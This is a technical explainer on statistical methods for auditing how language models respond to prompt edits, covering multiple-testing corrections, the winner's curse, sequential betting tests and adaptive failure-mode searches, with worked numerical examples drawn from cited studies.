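| Weather sentence | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| New name | 0.41 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.75 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Six edits are significant without a correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, three with Holm and one with Bonferroni. The hedging-words edit misses its own Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off but still counts as significant because the next edit in the list meets its cut-off.

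The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on what the auditor will do with the results. Holm is better if the auditor will report that a company's model treats women differently, because even one false alarm would be serious. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening 500 edits to decide which deserve a closer look, because a few false leads are acceptable.

### Re-counting the persona table

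Rauba and colleagues recommend Bonferroni as the default for audits of many edits, but the significance levels in their table of nine models and eight personas are uncorrected. Of the 72 tests, 18 have p-values below 0.05 and 11 have p-values below 0.01. If no persona had any effect, the expected numbers would be 3.6 and 0.7. Some personas therefore changed some models' answers, but it is less clear which personas affected which models.

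The Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/72 ≈ 0.0007. Only the comedian persona results for GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-8B could meet it, but the table gives their p-values only as below 0.001. A test with B random permutations can't give a p-value below 1/(1 + B), so meeting the cut-off takes at least 1,439 permutations. With 1,000, no result in the table could have met it, however large the effect. Holm's method couldn't find more than these two results significant either.

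Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% keeps both comedian results whatever their exact p-values, because the cut-off for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0014. At 10% it keeps at least the 11 results with p-values below 0.01. Eight of these involve non-medical personas, and the other three involve medical personas with small models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-9B and SmolLM-135M).

The auditor also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple testing. Someone who wants to know only how GPT-4 reacts to personas has eight tests and a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.006, which the comedian result clearly meets. The auditor has to choose the group before seeing the results, since they could otherwise shrink it until something became significant.

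### What a correction costs in samples

With a stricter cut-off, the auditor needs more answers to keep the same power. In the sample-size formula for two rates, a Bonferroni correction over 20 tests raises the factor (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85 to (3.02 + 0.84)² ≈ 14.9, so the auditor needs about 1.9 times as many answers. Detecting a fall from 90% to 65% then takes about 76 answers per prompt instead of 40. With only 40, the power would drop from 80% to about 41%.

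The cost rises slowly after that. For 72 tests the factor is 2.3, and for 1,000 tests it is 3.1.

### Finding the worst edit

Some auditors search for the edit that does the most damage. Suppose 20 edits all leave the rate of "yes" at 90%, and the auditor collects 20 answers to each. The lowest count of "yes" answers for any edit will average about 15 out of 20, so the worst-looking edit will seem to have cut the rate by about 14 points, although it had no effect.

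This is the winner's curse, the selection effect that also exaggerates the fall on a benchmark's worst 10% of questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias arises even though the model stays fixed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it by choosing the best of several rewritten prompts on sets of 8 to 256 questions and rechecking the gains on separate questions. The true gains were smaller than the measured ones by about as much as a model of sampling noise predicted.

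The remedy is to keep the chosen edit unchanged, collect fresh answers to both the original and the perturbed prompt, and run one test on only those answers. This test needs no correction for the number of edits tried, even if the auditor wrote each new edit after seeing how the last one did.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a similar two-stage procedure for finding which kinds of question a model gets wrong. They selected patterns using half the questions, then kept only those with the same direction and a gap of at least 10 points in the other half. In simulations of their 160-question audit with no real patterns, their selection rule found at least one false pattern in 11.0% of audits, and at least one passed the check in 3.3%. When they selected patterns with Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% instead, the figures were 5.4% and 1.4%.

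Splitting the data reduces power. With 80 questions in each half, the error rates had to differ by about 36 percentage points for the procedure to have an 80% chance of confirming a real pattern. An auditor of prompt edits has less of a problem because they can collect new answers from the model whenever they need them.

### The average edit and the worst possible edit

A sample of edits can support a claim about edits of that kind, such as "three random typos change the advice for fewer than 1% of prompts", but not the claim that no set of three typos changes the advice.

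If a prompt has 500 places where two neighboring letters could swap, there are about 20.7 million possible sets of three swaps. If the auditor tries 300 sets at random on a deterministic model and none changes the advice, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful sets is about 1%. That still allows about 200,000 harmful sets, and a malicious user needs only one. More sampling lowers the limit, but it reaches zero only if the auditor tries every set.

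Correcting for multiple tests limits false alarms but doesn't guard against missed failures, so it can't establish that no harmful edit exists. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) controls the false discovery rate when it validates behavioral changes, and lists rare and adversarial failures among those its method may miss. However, a single harmful edit, confirmed on new answers, is enough to disprove the claim that none exists.

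### Checking the p-value as answers arrive

Testing repeatedly as answers come in, and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, raises the false alarm rate. An auditor who pays for every answer has a reason to do this, for example by testing after the first 20 answers and collecting 20 more each time the result is not significant. With ten equally spaced checks on normally distributed data, the false alarm rate of a 5% test rises to about 19%, and with 20 checks to about 25%. An auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a true null hypothesis, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

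If the number of checks is fixed in advance, the auditor can divide 0.05 by that number to get the significance threshold for each check. This doesn't work if the auditor wants the option of extending the audit. It is also stricter than necessary when there are many checks, because successive checks use mostly the same data.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting controls the false alarm rate no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before seeing each new observation. The bets must never make the wealth negative, and the wealth must not grow on average if the null hypothesis is true. The wealth at any moment is then an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1.

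The auditor rejects when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. In a fair game, gamblers who start with $1 and plan to stop at $20 can't leave with more than $1 on average, so their chance of reaching $20 is at most 5%.

Suppose the auditor suspects that spelling mistakes lower the rate of "yes". In each round, they collect one answer to the original prompt and one to the misspelled prompt. They multiply the wealth by 1.5 if only the original gets "yes", multiply it by 0.5 if only the misspelled prompt does, and leave it unchanged if the answers agree. If both prompts have the same rate of "yes", the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1.

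| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Misspelled | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Multiplier | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wealth | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1.69 |

The auditor can stop after seven more disagreements if they all go against the misspelled prompt, because the wealth is then 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 28.8, which is above 20. If the true rates are 90% and 65%, the wealth takes slightly under 40 pairs on average to reach 20, though an unlucky audit can take far longer.

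Because the auditor can stop at any time, this test needs more evidence to reject. With no disagreements in the other direction, it needs eight to reject at the 0.05 level, while a one-sided sign test with its sample size fixed in advance needs five. If the budget runs out and the highest wealth reached is 12, the auditor can't reject at that level but can report a valid p-value of 1/12 ≈ 0.08.

Bets must be on independent units. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, a 2026 framework for auditing models that read stock charts, bets on whole episodes because the pairs within each episode are correlated.

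To test 20 edits, the auditor can apply a Bonferroni correction by requiring a wealth of 20/0.05 = 400 for each edit, instead of the 1/0.05 = 20 required when testing only one. Wealth grows exponentially when an edit matters, so reaching 400, which is 20 squared, takes roughly twice as many pairs on average as reaching 20.

### A sequential test for changed models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for a company or regulator that wants to know whether a model still behaves as it did when it passed its safety evaluation. It needs a score between 0 and 1 for the behavior of interest, such as toxicity, and works in rounds:

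1. Send a new prompt to both the baseline model and the current model, and score both answers.
2. Feed each score to a small neural network φ, trained only on earlier rounds to give higher values to the baseline's scores. Its outputs always lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5.
3. Multiply the wealth by [1 + φ(baseline score) − φ(current score)] / e^ε.
4. Stop and report a change if the wealth reaches 1/α. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and continue.

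The network learns which differences to bet on, so the test can detect changes in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor will accept. Richter and colleagues measure change by the neural net distance, which is the largest difference that any network of the chosen type could show between its average output on one model's scores and its average output on the other's. If the true distance is at most ε, the multiplier averages at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. For example, if ε is 0.05 and φ gives 0.2 for the baseline's score and −0.1 for the current model's, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3/1.051 ≈ 1.24.

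In the toxicity experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during fine-tuning. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, they report detecting almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original. Detecting changes in more distant versions took fewer prompts.

They also trained Llama on five groups of unrelated tasks, and toxicity rose each time. The test detected each of these models in all 24 repetitions when the tolerance was 0.0038, the distance produced by changing the sampling settings. It detected them less often as the tolerance was raised toward each model's estimated distance from the original.

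For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama's answers with and without worked examples in the prompt, 0.0072. The test then compared Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Average BLEU, a word-overlap score, was 0.168 for Llama, 0.177 for Llama with examples and 0.297 for Aya. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger models, the examples alone raised Llama's BLEU from 0.079 to 0.121, almost matching Aya's 0.123. The tolerance rose to 0.0604, and the test found no significant difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples.

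The tolerance was thus eight times as large for the model that was more sensitive to its prompt. A tolerance based on the model's own variability, like one based on a range of equivalent wordings, allows larger changes in a fragile model. The neural net distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the toxic versions, the estimate kept rising until the researchers had used their whole prompt set, so the meaning of a tolerance of 0.01 depends on the network and the amount of training data.

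To show the danger of repeated checks, Richter and colleagues compared their test with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts. They ran both on pairs of answers from the same model. Across 72 runs, 24 for each of three models, their test gave one false alarm and the repeated test gave four. That is a rate of 5.6% for the repeated test, whereas 160 checks would usually raise it above 30%. The rate was probably low because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, so their scores rose and fell together, which makes a test for independent samples too cautious. The mathematical argument against repeated checks is stronger than the evidence from this experiment.

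### Adapting the test to prompts

Richter and colleagues designed their test for one prompt and two models. To audit an edit, the auditor keeps the model fixed and sends it the original prompt and the perturbed prompt in each round, in random order. Three other changes are necessary:

- The scoring function may look at the prompt as well as the answer. It should see the original prompt in both cases, or the typos themselves could alter the score.
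- For a claim about many questions, each round needs a new question. For a claim about one prompt, each round needs a fresh pair of answers to it.
- The tolerance should come from harmless paraphrases of the same prompts, not from a different model or sampling setting.

The adapted test addresses only the overall distribution of scores, so it can't detect right and wrong answers trading places in equal numbers.

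The test also cannot show that an edit is harmless, because it either rejects the null hypothesis or keeps running. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, combine betting with an equivalence margin to decide whether an update made accuracy better, worse or negligibly different. They run four one-sided tests and require each to reach a wealth of 2/α, because up to two of the four null hypotheses can be true at once. An auditor could score each question +1 if only the perturbed prompt gets a right answer, −1 if only the original does, and 0 otherwise. The method treats each question's outcome as fixed, so the verdict would apply to those questions and sampled answers, not to the model's answer probabilities.

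Reusing stored answers to the original prompt saves model calls but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, compare a stream of new data with a stored sample. Their proof that the method controls false alarms holds only in the limit as the stored sample grows, although 30 stored items were enough in their experiments. The method controls the average time until a false alarm rather than the probability of ever having one, which suits monitoring with no planned end.

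### Choosing the next case from the results so far

A betting test also lets the auditor decide which case to try next by looking at earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use this to hunt for failure modes, which they define as groups making up at least 5% of cases on which the model's accuracy is below a threshold q. They test two null hypotheses at once:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the auditor has found one.
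- The auditor's null is that, after a budget of m cases, the auditor's search will have settled on failing groups. Rejecting it means that the model has passed this particular audit.

In the simplest version, the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is some value below q. If q is 85% and the auditor bets on 65%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33 and a right one by 0.65/0.85 ≈ 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row bring the wealth to about 30 and end the audit. The most powerful version in the experiments also estimates the failure rate from earlier answers, and splits the wealth across different starting times in case the search is slow to find a weak group.

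At most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, so testing both requires no correction. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues also prove that no valid procedure can have a probability above α of passing a model before using up the budget.

One study used questions from GPQA to simulate a model that was weak at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could show it with about 15 to 25 cases, and adaptive searches found it more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. The study then audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. With a threshold of 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

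Passing is a much weaker result than failing. Formally, it means that at least one group the auditor tried after the budget ran out was not a failure mode, and a careless search will easily find such a group. The fixed sampling plans often passed models that had a weakness, and the researchers warn against treating a pass as evidence of robustness. A pass implies that no failure mode exists only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the search is certain to eventually find a failure mode when there is one.

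The guarantee on failures also requires the auditor to draw each case at random from the chosen group. Suppose 5 of 1,000 questions always fail and the rest never do. The worst possible group of 50 still has 90% accuracy, so the model's null is true at a threshold of 85%. But an auditor who picks out four of the five bad questions one by one will still reject the null. According to an appendix, the auditor in the experiments chooses the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which is this kind of selection. It did no harm in the simulation, where accuracy was the same for all questions of one subject and level.

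To search for harmful prompt edits this way, the auditor would treat each combination of a question and an edit as a case and define groups such as "typos in drug names". The threshold must allow for sampling noise. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two of its answers to the same prompt will match only 82% of the time. So if the score is agreement with the original answer, the model would fall below a threshold of 85% even if no edit had any effect.
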